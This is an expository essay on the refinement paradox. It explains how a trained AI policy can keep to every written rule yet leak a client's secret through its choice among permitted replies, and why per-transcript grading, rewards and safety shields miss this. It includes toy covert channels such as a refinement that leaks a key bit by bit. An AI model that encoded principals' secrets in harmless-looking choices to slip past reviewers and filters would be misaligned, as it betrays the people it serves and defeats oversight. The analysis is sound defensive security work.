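# Trained policies as refinements of permissive specifications: when permitted choices depend on secrets

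## What are a permissive specification, a refinement and a secret-dependent choice?

A specification describes what a system may and may not do. Most specifications are permissive, meaning that they allow several behaviours in the same situation and leave somebody or something else to choose one. The system's builders narrow the specification until few behaviours remain, which computer scientists call refinement. Many requirements still hold after refinement, because a system that does fewer of the allowed things still does only allowed things. Confidentiality may not, because the choice among allowed behaviours can carry information. If the choice is secret-dependent, meaning that it varies with something an observer should not learn, the system leaks information without doing anything forbidden. The same question arises for AI systems, since training also settles on one way of behaving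 among the many that the developers would have accepted.

Suppose an AI assistant negotiates by message for a client who is selling a flat. The secret is a bit h, which is 1 if the client has a rival offer and 0 if not. The buyer would like to know h, because she can bid low and wait if there is no rival. The assistant knows h from the client's brief, so its choice of reply can depend on h. Its rule is to be polite and never mention other offers. When the buyer's first bid arrives, the assistant could send either of two replies. Reply A is "Thank you, you will hear from us tomorrow." Reply B is "Many thanks, we will write to you tomorrow." The rule permits both, and nobody cares which one it sends.

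Now suppose that the assistant sends A whenever h = 1 and B whenever h = 0. Every message is polite, and none mentions an offer, so a reviewer who checks every conversation separately finds no breach of the rule. But a buyer who knows this pattern can infer h from the first line. She might have learned the pattern by buying through the same assistant before and finding out afterwards which sellers had rivals, or by hiring the assistant herself and trying it with both briefs. Heisel, Pfitzmann and Santen argue in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement* that unless designers mean to rely on obscurity, they must assume that an adversary knows how the system is built and how it behaves.

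People now give such assistants their mail, calendars and bargaining positions, and an assistant that works for many people holds facts about each of them that others would pay for. If its harmless choices vary with those facts, even the strictest check of its messages one at a time will miss the leak.

The assistant's habit is a secret-dependent choice: a choice among permitted actions in which the outcome, or its probability, varies with a secret. The definition includes probability because a leak can be partial. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) asks what an observer who has read a program's text can deduce about a hidden variable h from a visible variable v. If the program sets v to 0, the observer learns nothing about h. If it sets v to the remainder of h divided by 2, she learns whether h is odd or even, and if it sets v to h, she learns its exact value. Similarly, an assistant that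 sends A only somewhat more often when there is a rival offer gives the buyer a hint, though the hints can add up over a long exchange.

### Runs, and requirements on runs

Most of the security literature's precise terms for these ideas rely on traces. A trace records the inputs, states and outputs of one run of a system, in order. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of all traces it can produce. Its traces are infinite, so a run that ends repeats its last state forever. For the negotiating assistant, a run can be reduced to a pair, the value of h and the reply. The four possible pairs are (1, A), (1, B), (0, A) and (0, B). The rule allows all four, but the assistant with the habit produces only (1, A) and (0, B).

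A trace property is a requirement that one can check on each run separately. Formally, it is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file, which one can check by looking for a read followed by a write in each run. "Every reply is polite" and "no reply mentions another offer" are also trace properties.

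Other requirements concern all the runs together. Take the demand that a service answer within a second on average. If the average is over the requests within each run, every run passes or fails by its own record. If the average is over all runs, a slow run may be tolerable or not, depending on how fast the others were, and nobody can tell by looking at it alone. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this wider sort a hyperproperty. Formally it is a set of sets of traces: a list, so to speak, of the acceptable systems, each given by everything it can do. (They also call such requirements "security policies", an unlucky clash with machine learning, where a policy is something else.)

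"The reply reveals nothing about h" is a hyperproperty. Whether the run (1, A) is acceptable depends on whether the same system can also produce (0, A). If it can, a buyer who receives A cannot tell whether there is a rival; otherwise, the buyer can infer that there is one.

Stating such a requirement means separating secret data, called "high" in the security literature, which the observer must not learn, from public data, called "low", which she can see. Here h is secret and the messages are public. Public data tend to include more than the specification suggests. Heisel and colleagues give their example system, a sender and a receiver joined by an untrusted network, a "window" that contains everything an outsider may observe, and they decide that it will show only the length of each message. They also point out that a real implementation always lets an adversary distinguish more than the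 specification can express. The buyer, too, sees more than the letter A or B. She sees how long the reply took and how it was punctuated, and either could vary with h.

Noninterference requires that what an observer sees does not depend on secrets. In the original setting of military clearances, it meant that commands from highly cleared users have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. For the assistant, it means that changing only h leaves the buyer's side of the conversation the same. Systems with open choices need a looser requirement, and a common one is that whatever the buyer sees could have occurred under either value of h. The rule as a whole, with its four runs, meets that requirement, but the two-run assistant does not.

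The two-run assistant is nevertheless a refinement of the rule. In Clarkson and Schneider's definition, one specification refines another if its set of behaviours is a subset of the other's. The rule has nine refinements, including itself, because for each of the two values of h the assistant can send only A, only B, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. In three of these, the buyer can receive the same replies whatever h is. In the other six, at least one reply reveals h to her. A refinement of a confidential system may therefore leak the secret, which security researchers call the refinement paradox.

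### How training settles an open choice

In machine learning, a policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that takes what the system has seen so far and yields an action. The assistant's policy takes in the client's brief and the buyer's messages and yields the next message. In a modern assistant, the policy is a large language model, a network with a great many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, so no programmer needs to write "if there is a rival offer, send A" for the assistant to behave that way.

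A language model is first trained to predict a huge amount of text. Post-training is everything developers do after that to turn the model into a usable assistant. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more select set of examples. For the negotiating assistant, the examples might be a few thousand past negotiations by good human agents. The model would pick up the agents' manners and habits, including habits they did not know they had.

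Another method is reinforcement learning. The model acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The developers of the assistant could let it conduct many practice sales and use the final price as the reward. They may well penalise rudeness and any mention of other offers, but not the choice between A and B, since either reply is acceptable to them. Training will still leave the policy with some way of choosing, which might be a fixed reply, a nearly random choice, or a choice that depends on the brief. Which of these the reward favours depends on whether making the choice depend on the brief increases the reward.

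So a trained policy resembles a refinement of what its makers permitted, with the difference that no person made the decisions that narrowed it. (Whether the resemblance is exact is a harder matter, not least because a trained model may also do things that nobody permitted.)

### "Either will do" and "she cannot tell which"

People who write specifications leave choices open for two quite different reasons, and they usually write both down in the same way.

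One reason a specification leaves choices open is that its writer wants to fix what matters and leave the rest to whoever builds the system. Computer Things' *Nondeterminism in Formal Specification* (2024) presents open choices as a means of abstraction, with a password check as the example. Working code has to hash the submitted password, fetch the stored hash and compare the two, but little of that detail belongs in a specification. Runde, Refsdal and Stølen, in *Relating Computer Systems to Sequence Diagrams*, call this kind of open choice underspecification. Any permitted option is acceptable, so nobody should mind when the builder removes the choice.

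The other reason to leave a choice open is that the system must be able to produce every one of the alternatives, which Runde and colleagues call inherent nondeterminism. Their example is a gambling machine that takes a dime or a quarter and then either pays out a dollar with the message "You won" or shows "You lost". If we read this description as underspecification, it allows a machine that accepts only dimes and on which every player loses, because the description permits everything that machine does. No player would accept that reading, so the specification has to keep winning possible, and a builder who makes every play a loss has not met it.

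To protect a secret, a choice must stay open in the implementation, like the gambling machine's. If the buyer sees A, and A could have come from a seller with or without a rival offer, the open choice protects the client. Heisel and colleagues report that the security researcher Jürjens distinguishes open choices that leave room for implementation decisions, which a refinement may remove, from those that protect secrets, which it may not. By his account, earlier formal theories did not separate the two, which led to anomalies.

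Someone checking the assistant's rule for confidentiality sees that it allows both replies for both kinds of seller, and concludes that the reply reveals nothing. Someone building or training the assistant sees that both replies are acceptable, and lets the policy settle into any pattern of choosing between them. Both have read the rule sensibly, but the first conclusion holds only while both replies remain possible for both kinds of seller, and the rule allows the builder to fix which reply each kind gets.

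Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2010), in *Safe Equivalences for Security Properties*, find this confusion in the definitions of secrecy themselves. Several of these definitions implicitly assume that every alternative in the specification will remain possible in every implementation, or at least that the adversary will believe so. But in the study of concurrent programs, where the notation comes from, a program is correct if the specification permits everything it does, even if it never does most of what is permitted.

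Alvim and colleagues describe a sender with a secret, either a or b, and three receivers, only one of which will get it. One receiver always prints a, another always prints b, and the third prints whatever it receives. Definitions of security that compare only the possible printouts count this system as secure, because either letter can appear whichever secret is sent. But the third receiver reveals the secret. To hide this, the scheduler, which picks the receiver, would have to know the secret and compensate. For example, when the secret is b and an a should appear, it must send the secret to the receiver that always prints a. Alvim and colleagues call a scheduler that helps in this way angelic, and one that may pick the worst alternative demonic. They think it is reckless to rely on an angelic scheduler. They add that a scheduler should not be able to base its choices on the secret at all,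 because otherwise nearly every protocol would be insecure.

Morgan builds the same limit into his programs. An adversary may settle an open choice between two program steps, but it cannot see the hidden variable when it chooses. The negotiating assistant lacks this protection because the policy that picks between A and B has the client's brief as part of its input, and needs it for nearly everything else it does.

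The client needs the reply to be unrelated to h, so "unpredictability" is also a slightly misleading name for the requirement. An assistant that always sends A is perfectly predictable, yet it reveals nothing about h, just like one that flips a fair coin for every message. The assistant with the habit looks unpredictable to a newcomer, who sees A from one seller and B from the next, and it would pass a test that only checked whether both replies appear in the archive. The rule "The assistant may send A or B" does not require the reply to be unrelated to h. A rule that did would have to be something like "choose between A and B without regard to the client's other offers", and no single conversation could show whether the assistant had followed it.

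## Why can narrowing a specification break confidentiality?

Programmers often refine a specification in steps, proving at each step that the new version allows only behavior the previous one allowed, so that the finished program satisfies the original specification. In the late 1980s, security researchers found that this process can fail to preserve secrecy. Jeremy Jacob wrote about the problem in *On the Derivation of Secure Components*, and McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994), credits Daryl McCullough with noting that ordinary refinement fails to preserve many confidentiality properties.

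Clarkson and Schneider give a short example. A system holds a secret bit h, and its specification allows it to output 0, 1, or the value of h. The security requirement is that the set of possible outputs does not depend on h. The system meets this requirement because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever h is. If a builder narrows the specification so that the system always outputs h, the new system is a valid refinement, because the original could already produce every one of its outputs. But the new system reveals the secret.

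It is tempting to blame the third option, because nobody should write "or the value of h" into a specification that is meant to protect h. But that option makes no difference to the set of runs. Write each run as a pair, the secret bit first and the output second:

| Instruction | Run if h = 0 | Run if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| output 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| output 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| output h | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

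Every run in the last row also appears in the first two rows. A specification that requires only an output of 0 or 1 has the same four runs, so "always output h" refines it too. The negotiating assistant's rule is a similarly harmless-looking specification. If we count reply A as 1 and reply B as 0, the rule has these four runs, and the assistant with the habit has the two in the last row.

### Four runs, then two

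The requirement that fails here has a standard formula. McCullough proposed generalized noninterference for systems with open choices, and McLean reformulated it. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, a set of runs T has the property if

for all t₁ and t₂ in T there is a t₃ in T such that secret-inputs(t₃) = secret-inputs(t₁) and public-events(t₃) = public-events(t₂).

Any secret input that can occur must be able to occur together with any public behaviour that can occur. McLean treats this as a closure condition, under which combining the secret input of one run, t₁, with the public events of another, t₂, must give another possible run of the system. An observer who has seen the public events of t₂ then cannot rule out the secret input of t₁.

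The set of all four runs passes the test because splicing any two runs t₁ and t₂ gives a pair of bits, and every pair of bits is in the set. Deleting (0, 1) and (1, 0) leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1). If t₁ is (1, 1) and t₂ is (0, 0), the formula requires a run with secret 1 and public 0, which has been deleted. The condition therefore fails, and in both remaining runs the public bit equals the secret.

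Deleting the single run (0, 1) breaks the condition, because the pair t₁ = (0, 0) and t₂ = (1, 1) then lacks the third run that the condition requires. An observer who sees a 1 now knows that the secret is 1, although one who sees a 0 still cannot be sure. Removing both runs with public bit 1 preserves confidentiality, because the public bit is then always 0, as with an assistant that always sends the same reply.

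An odder refinement removes both runs in which the secret is 0. The remaining runs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), still satisfy the formula because they can be spliced freely, but anybody who knows the system now knows that h is 1. Morgan (2009) gives this as a simple form of the refinement paradox. Classical refinement allows a builder to replace a secret that can have two values with one that can have only one, which is then no longer a secret. Generalized noninterference misses this because it treats the secret as an outside input and requires only that public events not reveal it. That assumption is fair for the negotiating assistant, since the client's circumstances fix h and no developer can remove the clients who have no rival offer.

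### Why a ban on bad runs survives

Refinement cannot break a trace property. A system T has the trace property P when T is a subset of P. Any refinement of T is a subset of T, so it is also a subset of P. For example, "no reply mentions another offer" holds for all four of the assistant's runs, so it holds for any two of them.

Generalized noninterference differs because its definition includes the words "there is a t₃". It requires that certain runs be present if others are, rather than forbidding any particular run, so a builder who deletes runs may delete one that the remaining runs require. McLean describes this requirement in terms of what the system could have done otherwise.

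He uses the failure to prove that such requirements are not trace properties. Suppose a system has users with high clearance and users with low clearance, and the requirement is that any legal behaviour on the low side be possible together with any legal behaviour on the high side. A system that can produce every trace meets this requirement. If the requirement were a trace property, it would be a set of acceptable traces, and that set would have to contain every trace for this system to pass. Every other system would then pass too. But a system whose only runs are those in which each high-level input appears a moment later as low-level output does not meet the requirement, because it reveals every secret to low-clearance users.

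Eliminating some of the outputs a specification permits is enough to turn a channel that carried no information into one that does. McLean points out in a footnote that this problem is separate from the one builders of secure systems are used to worrying about, in which an implementation adds something the specification never mentioned, such as a delay or a message length.

He also shows that narrowing a specification can threaten integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. For example, a system might take a set of integers from each user and return them in some order. Confidentiality may require that high-level input cannot affect the order a low-level user sees, and integrity may require that low-level input cannot affect the order a high-level user sees. Availability may require that low-level activity cannot slow the system down for high-level users. All three require that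 alternative behaviors remain possible together, and an implementer who is free to pick any order or delay can break each of them without returning a wrong list.

### Devious refinements

Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, ask what a malicious developer could do with this freedom while still delivering a mechanically checked proof that the program meets its specification. They work mainly in the B Method, in which developers write an abstract "machine", refine it towards a program, and prove the conditions that a tool generates at each step.

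A simple example is a machine with no memory and one operation, go, which returns either true or false. One obvious refinement always returns true, and another always returns false. The "devious" refinement adds a hidden variable and loads a private key into it as a number. Each call to go returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number, rounding down. If the key is 13, the first four calls return false, true, false, false, which are the binary digits of 13 from last to first (with false for 1). A caller who knows the trick can read a 256-bit key in 256 calls. The refinement is still valid, because each answer is true or false, as the specification requires.

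A second example, closer to ordinary software, is a login manager that stores accounts and passwords and has an operation that returns the list of existing accounts. The specification requires the list to contain every existing account once and nothing else, in any order. In the malicious refinement, the developer controls a variable called guess. The operation returns the list sorted if the administrator's password comes before guess in the ordering of passwords, and reversed otherwise. By changing guess between calls, the developer can halve the range of possible passwords each time, so finding the right one among a million would take about twenty calls.

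Jaeger and Hardin made these examples simple on purpose, and they report no real system sabotaged in this way. They do warn that real Trojan horses are hard to detect, and that people tend to use formal proof to reduce testing and code review. The proof obligations are the same whatever the developer intends, so a program that sorted its list one way or the other by accident, because of some quirk in how it read the password file, would also satisfy them.

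### Refinement attacks and moles

In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong define a refinement attack as one that makes a seemingly secure program insecure by settling its open choices. Their example program reads a value x from a secret channel, then outputs 0 or 1 on a public channel. The program is secure if a coin toss settles the choice, but the output may leak information about x if the choice is a function of x.

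Their remedy is to require that the program leak nothing, however the choices are made. They model each way of making the choices as a list of zeros and ones fixed before the program starts. At each open choice, the program follows the next entry in the list. A program passes if, for every such list, whatever the public observer sees could also have occurred had the secret user behaved differently.

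Using a single list to settle a program's choices can leak a secret, even if whoever wrote the list knew nothing about that secret. Suppose a program reads a secret x and, if x is 0, uses the next entry in the list to choose between two options that both do nothing. It then publicly outputs 0 or 1, according to the next unused entry. If the list begins 1, 0 and x is 0, the first choice uses up the 1, so the program outputs 0. If x is 1, the program skips that choice and outputs 1. The output therefore equals the secret. O'Neill and colleagues prevent this by giving secret and public choices separate lists, so that the number of secret choices cannot change which entries the public choices use.

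With that change, the first program passes if its choice counts as public. They acknowledge a limit to the guarantee. A list that exists before the run cannot depend on the values variables take during it, so the model excludes a chooser that looks at x and then decides. The model covers choices that a compiler settles in advance, and they leave choices that depend on the running program to future work. The negotiating assistant's choices depend on the running program, so the guarantee does not cover them.

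A program can leak a secret even when both outputs remain possible. In another of their programs, the public output is 0 with probability 0.99 if the secret is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Both outputs are possible for either kind of secret, so the program passes if its probabilistic choice is treated as nondeterministic. But a single output almost reveals whether the secret is odd or even. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the observer gains about 0.92 of a bit. O'Neill and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition, which requires each public behaviour to have the same probability whatever the secret user does.

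So far, the observer has inferred a secret from a pattern. In *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, McIver and Morgan distinguish this from a second danger, which they credit to the computer scientist A. W. Roscoe, that the person who holds the secret may want to leak it. This "mole" can pass information to an accomplice through an agreed code. McIver and Morgan say this can happen whenever a system contains demonic choices, because such a choice might go in whatever way suits the mole.

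In a program that O'Neill and colleagues take from Wittbold and Johnson, a secret user can deliberately leak information to an outsider. The program picks a bit x, shows it to the secret user, reads a bit y from her, and publishes the exclusive-or of x and y, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If the outsider cannot predict x, the published bit reveals nothing about y, because either value of y could have produced it. A one-time pad protects messages in the same way. But because the secret user has seen x, she can send a bit z by entering the exclusive-or of z and x. The two copies of x cancel, and the program publishes z. The outsider receives z without learning what she entered. O'Neill and colleagues therefore protect the user's strategy, meaning the rule by which she picks each input from what she has seen so far, as well as the inputs. The leak closes if the program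 chooses x by a fair coin toss and does not show it to her.

McIver and Morgan measure how much a mole or a bad refinement could send by taking the worst case over all ways of settling the choices. For the instruction "set the public variable to any value", this is the number of bits in the secret or in the public variable, whichever is smaller. A choice among four public values can carry at most two bits, and under a permissive specification one has to assume that it carries both. For the assistant with two replies, the limit is one bit per message, which is all that h contains.

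### Is it a paradox?

Several people who write about the refinement paradox dislike the name. McIver and Morgan say in a footnote that it is not a paradox. Refinement preserves some properties and not others. It does not preserve confidentiality, just as it does not preserve speed, since a correct implementation of a fast algorithm's specification may be very slow.

Jaeger and Hardin call the name "refinement paradox" an overstatement, because refinement treats a system as a black box and constrains its output, while confidentiality requires that the way the system produces that output not depend on the secret. They support this with a repaired login manager whose specification requires the list of accounts to be a fixed function of the set of accounts, so the final result can no longer vary with the password. A valid refinement can still reveal information about the password by waiting half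 as long when the password comes before `guess`, or by briefly placing the encoded password in the output before overwriting it.

The line between what a system does and how it does it depends on what counts as output. Clarkson and Schneider's definitions refer only to runs, so if a run records how long each answer took, timing becomes part of what the system does. The Boolean machine leaks its key even if runs record only outputs, because anyone who can compare those outputs with the ones another key would have produced can learn the key. Its secrecy still depends on what it outputs, but has to be judged across all possible keys rather than from one run.

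Roscoe takes a stricter view. McIver and Morgan quote him as saying it would take a "high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave insecurely. On this view, the specification was insecure from the start, and narrowing it only made that visible.

*Compositional Non-Interference for Fine-Grained Concurrent Programs* (Frumin, Krebbers and Birkedal, 2019) describes a small program that sets a shared variable to true, starts one thread that copies a secret into the variable and another that sets it to false, then returns the variable's current value. If the secret is a boolean, the program can return true or false whatever the secret's value, just as Clarkson and Schneider's system can output 0 or 1 whatever the value of h. Frumin and colleagues still consider the program insecure, because an attacker could choose a scheduler that always runs the leaking thread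 or could run the program many times. Repeated runs can also reveal h in Clarkson and Schneider's system, without any refinement. If the system chooses among 0, 1 and h with equal probability, it outputs 1 two-thirds of the time when h is 1 and one-third of the time when h is 0. After 51 runs with the same h, the more common output equals h about 99% of the time.

Roscoe's view condemns too much. A specification that says only "0 or 1" would count as insecure, even though a program that meets it by tossing a coin is harmless. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for wanting such specifications: secrets may have no influence on a scheduler, and a designer who doesn't know the probabilities may leave the choice open. The alternative is to settle every choice in advance, for instance by requiring the list of accounts to be in ascending order. Jaeger and Hardin consider that impractical as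 a general way to ensure confidentiality.

McIver and Morgan trace the conflict between refinement and confidentiality to a distinction that the usual notations cannot express. The specification "always set l to 0, or always set l to 1" is secure, because each of the two programs it allows ignores the secret h. The specification "always set l to either 0 or 1" is insecure, because it also allows the program that copies h into l. In the terms of the table above, the first is a list of two systems with two runs each, while the second is one system with all four runs. Standard models of programming merge the two systems into a single set of runs, which removes the difference.

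The writer usually wants something between the two, where the program can freely vary whether it sets l to 0 or 1 but cannot look at h when choosing. McIver and Morgan found that adding this kind of choice to the ordinary algebra of programs means giving up laws that programmers rely on. Later work tries to repair refinement itself. Examples are Mantel's *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (2001) and McIver (2009), who uses a semantics that distinguishes refinements that keep a secret from those that don't.

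Whether Roscoe's verdict on a specification is fair therefore depends on whether the mechanism that makes its open choices has access to the secret. A coin flip has no access, and a scheduler may or may not. The negotiating assistant's policy receives the secret at the start of every conversation, so his verdict is fair for the rule "send A or B".

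## Is a trained policy a refinement of what its makers permitted?

The assistant's policy relates to the rule "send A or B" in some of the ways a program relates to its specification, but nobody wrote the policy as a refinement of the rule or proved that it is one. Roscoe's verdict on the rule assumes that the comparison holds, so the places where it fails change what one can say about secrets.

Developers state what they permit by writing rules of conduct, giving graders a rubric for scoring transcripts, putting a filter between the model and the user, or, for robots and industrial controllers, adding a program that blocks unsafe actions. Each of these defines a set of actions the developers would accept in a given situation. When the buyer's first bid arrives, that set contains replies A and B.

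Formal models use a scheduler to get from such sets to actual behaviour. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, defines a scheduler as a function that takes the path a system has followed so far and picks one of the steps available next. Once the steps it would not pick are removed, the only uncertainty left is the randomness within the steps themselves. He describes implementing a software specification as choosing a scheduler that settles all its open choices, so the scheduler is a final result of refinement.

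Reinforcement learning defines a deterministic policy in almost the same way that Alvim defines a scheduler. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025), which presents a method for training several agents towards joint goals, defines it as a function from each finite path to an action. The two definitions match if the actions are the available steps.

One can also describe the rule as a very loose scheduler. In *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2013), a scheduler may return several options for a given history, and one scheduler refines another if, for every history, its options are a subset of the other's. The options there are agents who may act next, but the idea carries over to replies. The rule returns both A and B after every brief, and the assistant with the habit returns only one of them, so the assistant refines the rule in this sense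 too. The paper generally requires the scheduler to ignore what the secret user does, so that the schedule cannot become a channel, but nothing imposes that requirement on the assistant.

The developers' criteria serve as the specification, training makes the choices they leave open, and the policy is the resulting scheduler. The correspondence is exact for a policy that always obeys the rules and always picks the same action in the same situation, but most trained policies sometimes break the rules and sometimes act differently in the same situation.

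### Policies that break the rules

A system refines its specification only if none of its possible runs is forbidden. Programmers can prove this of a program, but the developers of a language model usually have only a sample of transcripts. Even a clean sample of a thousand is weak evidence, because a model that broke a rule in 0.3% of conversations would still produce a thousand clean transcripts about one time in twenty.

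Violation rates can also change when developers change nothing they care about. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on one fine-tuning recipe run three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random elements of training. All three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar lengths (132 to 152 words). But the share of answers missing the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. This is only three runs, and a missing line is a formatting error, not a leaked secret. Still, someone who checked only the best model would have underestimated how often models trained this way can omit the line.

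Strictly speaking, a policy that sometimes breaks the rule is not a refinement of it. Part of the comparison still works if we set the forbidden runs aside and look at how the policy distributes its choices over the permitted ones. This is reasonable for studying leaks through permitted behaviour, since a reviewer can catch forbidden behaviour by reading transcripts. It needs some care, because how often the policy breaks the rule may itself depend on the secret.

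### Sampling removes almost nothing

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the model's operator can change. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every text, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. (In practice many operators cut off the least likely tokens, and computers round very small numbers to zero, so "nearly every text" is safer.) At ordinary temperatures the assistant can therefore send A or B whatever the brief. It can also insult the buyer or tell her about the rival offer, however unlikely that is. The set of runs the policy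 can produce is larger than the set the rule permits, and training has not narrowed the possibilities.

This makes confidentiality rules about possible outputs worthless as a test of such a model. If every text is possible after every brief, any model satisfies generalized noninterference, however much its probabilities vary with h. (O'Neill and colleagues' odd-or-even program got past such a test in the same way.)

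In the assistant's case the first word settles the matter, because A begins with "Thank" and B with "Many". Suppose the model scores "Thank" one point above "Many" when h = 1, and one point below it when h = 0, and that all other openings are negligible. Suppose too that the buyer thinks the two kinds of seller equally likely. The formula then gives:

| Temperature | Chance of the habitual reply | Leakage per reply | Both replies possible for both kinds of seller? |
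|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bit | yes |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 bit | yes |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.94 bit | yes |
| 0 (always the top token) | 100% | 1 bit | no |

The leakage rises steadily as the temperature falls, while the test of possible outputs gives the same answer until the very last row.

The gap in scores can be much smaller than one point. If it is 0.01, a reply at temperature 1 reveals roughly 0.00002 bits about h, too little for any buyer to use. At temperature 0, the same model reveals h completely, because its reply depends only on the sign of the gap. Operators may choose temperature 0 to get repeatable answers. That choice is a refinement in the classical sense, made after training by someone who may never have thought about h.

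Sampling can come close to settling a choice even without this. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) drew ten programs per task from models given incomplete task descriptions. On MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and setting, yielded ten programs that behaved indistinguishably, even though the descriptions allowed several readings. Ten samples cannot rule out the other readings, though, because a reading with a 7% chance of being drawn would fail to appear in ten draws about half the time.

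### Grading one transcript at a time

A grader who scores one transcript at a time can check only trace properties, because she can't see what the assistant would have sent if the brief had been different.

Rewards have the same limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward depends on what happened in the run, and training raises its average. For the assistant's first reply the average is

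Σ_h P(h) × [ π(A | h) R(h, A) + π(B | h) R(h, B) ]

where π(A | h) is the probability that the policy sends A given h, and R(h, A) is the reward for doing so. If the developers really don't mind which reply goes out, then R(h, A) and R(h, B) are equal, and the expression in brackets comes to the same number whatever π is. An assistant that always sends A, one that tosses a coin and one with the habit all get the same score. The reward gives training no reason to avoid the habit. (If the two replies earn even slightly different rewards, training may have a reason to acquire it, which is a separate question.)

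Specifications written in logic don't automatically do better. Hsu and colleagues point out that the temporal logics commonly used to specify reinforcement learning goals describe individual traces. They built their method partly to handle requirements that relate one run to another, but their motivating examples concern coordination rather than secrecy. In one, a medical robot has to wait for a firefighting robot.

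All this suggests a weaker claim than "training refines the specification", and a more accurate one. Training replaces each open choice by probabilities, and those probabilities may depend on everything the policy receives, secrets included. If v stands for the public part of the conversation so far, the client needs

π(reply | h = 1, v) = π(reply | h = 0, v)

for every reply and every v. Neither the set of permitted replies nor a score attached to single transcripts implies this equation. A policy that breaks the rule in one conversation out of a thousand can be tested against it just as well as a policy that never does, and a model that gives every text some probability does not pass by default.

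### Behind a shield

The claim is easiest to check when something guarantees that the policy stays within the permitted set. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, guarantee this with a shield, a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment and enforces a written safety specification. In one version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one.

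Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at one to two litres a second while the valve is open, and drains at up to one litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every new valve setting has to last at least three seconds to reduce wear. They treat the problem as a game against the worst environment that fits these facts, and work out from which states the controller can still avoid a violation. The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow could add six litres. When the water gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Between these limits, the agent is free to learn whatever saves the most energy.

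Every run of agent and shield together provably satisfies the specification, provided the simplified model of the tank is right. The proof assumes nothing about what the agent has learned, so the guarantee holds for any policy, trained or not.

Nothing in their example is secret, but suppose the tank is in a house, the agent's input includes whether the family is away, and a neighbour can hear the valve. The shield receives only whether the tank is nearly empty, nearly full or somewhere between, so its list of safe actions can't depend on the family's movements except through the water level. The agent's policy can depend on them directly. If it fills the tank in short bursts when the family is home and in long ones when they are away, the tank never overflows, but the neighbour can tell when the house is empty. Valve patterns could carry far more than this one bit. Counting the patterns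 that the three-second rule allows gives an upper limit of about 0.55 bit a second, or nearly 2,000 bits an hour.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the same aim, a shield that treats the policy as a black box and steps in if and only if the system would otherwise violate its specification. This is sensible for safety and performance but a problem for confidentiality, because it leaves every harmless choice open, and those are the choices that can carry a secret unnoticed.

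The other version of the shield checks each action after the agent chooses it, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones with safe substitutes, as a filter on an assistant's messages might. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain part of the final policy even if training punishes them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The policy alone is then not a refinement of the specification, but the policy and the shield together are.

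The substitution can leak the secret. Suppose that when there is a rival offer, the negotiating assistant mentions it in one draft out of five. All its other drafts are A. A filter replaces each forbidden draft with B. The buyer then gets B in 20% of the cases with a rival offer and never in the others. Every message she receives obeys the rule, but when she gets B, she knows that there is a rival offer.

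A more elaborate safety specification would not help, because a shield of this kind acts only on the current run, while generalized noninterference requires that some other run be possible. Hsu and colleagues find the same limit in the multi-agent shields they review, which handle requirements on all runs but none of the form "for every run there is another".

### One pipeline, many policies

A policy's freedom to choose depends on how much its developers' criteria leave open. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides the classic evidence that such criteria leave a good deal open in machine learning generally. The paper calls a training pipeline underspecified if the pipeline could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. If the pipeline selects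 only on that score, it returns an arbitrary one of these models.

One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, case numbers determine only the difference β − 1/D. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both a disease with β = 0.4 that lasts five days and one with β = 0.25 that lasts twenty. By the usual formula, about 15% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic and about 48% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such models to the same early data and got predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The predicted peak depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

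They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection from groups of highly correlated variants. All of them performed similarly on British participants. Their performance varied much more on participants outside that group, and was only weakly related to their performance on the British participants (the rank correlation was 0.135). For larger models, they changed only small things such as the random seed. Fifty image classifiers trained this way had accuracies of about 75.9%, within a fraction of a percentage point of one another. Across the applications they studied, from medical imaging to language processing, they report that models that performed similarly on the ordinary test differed on tests of properties that matter in use.

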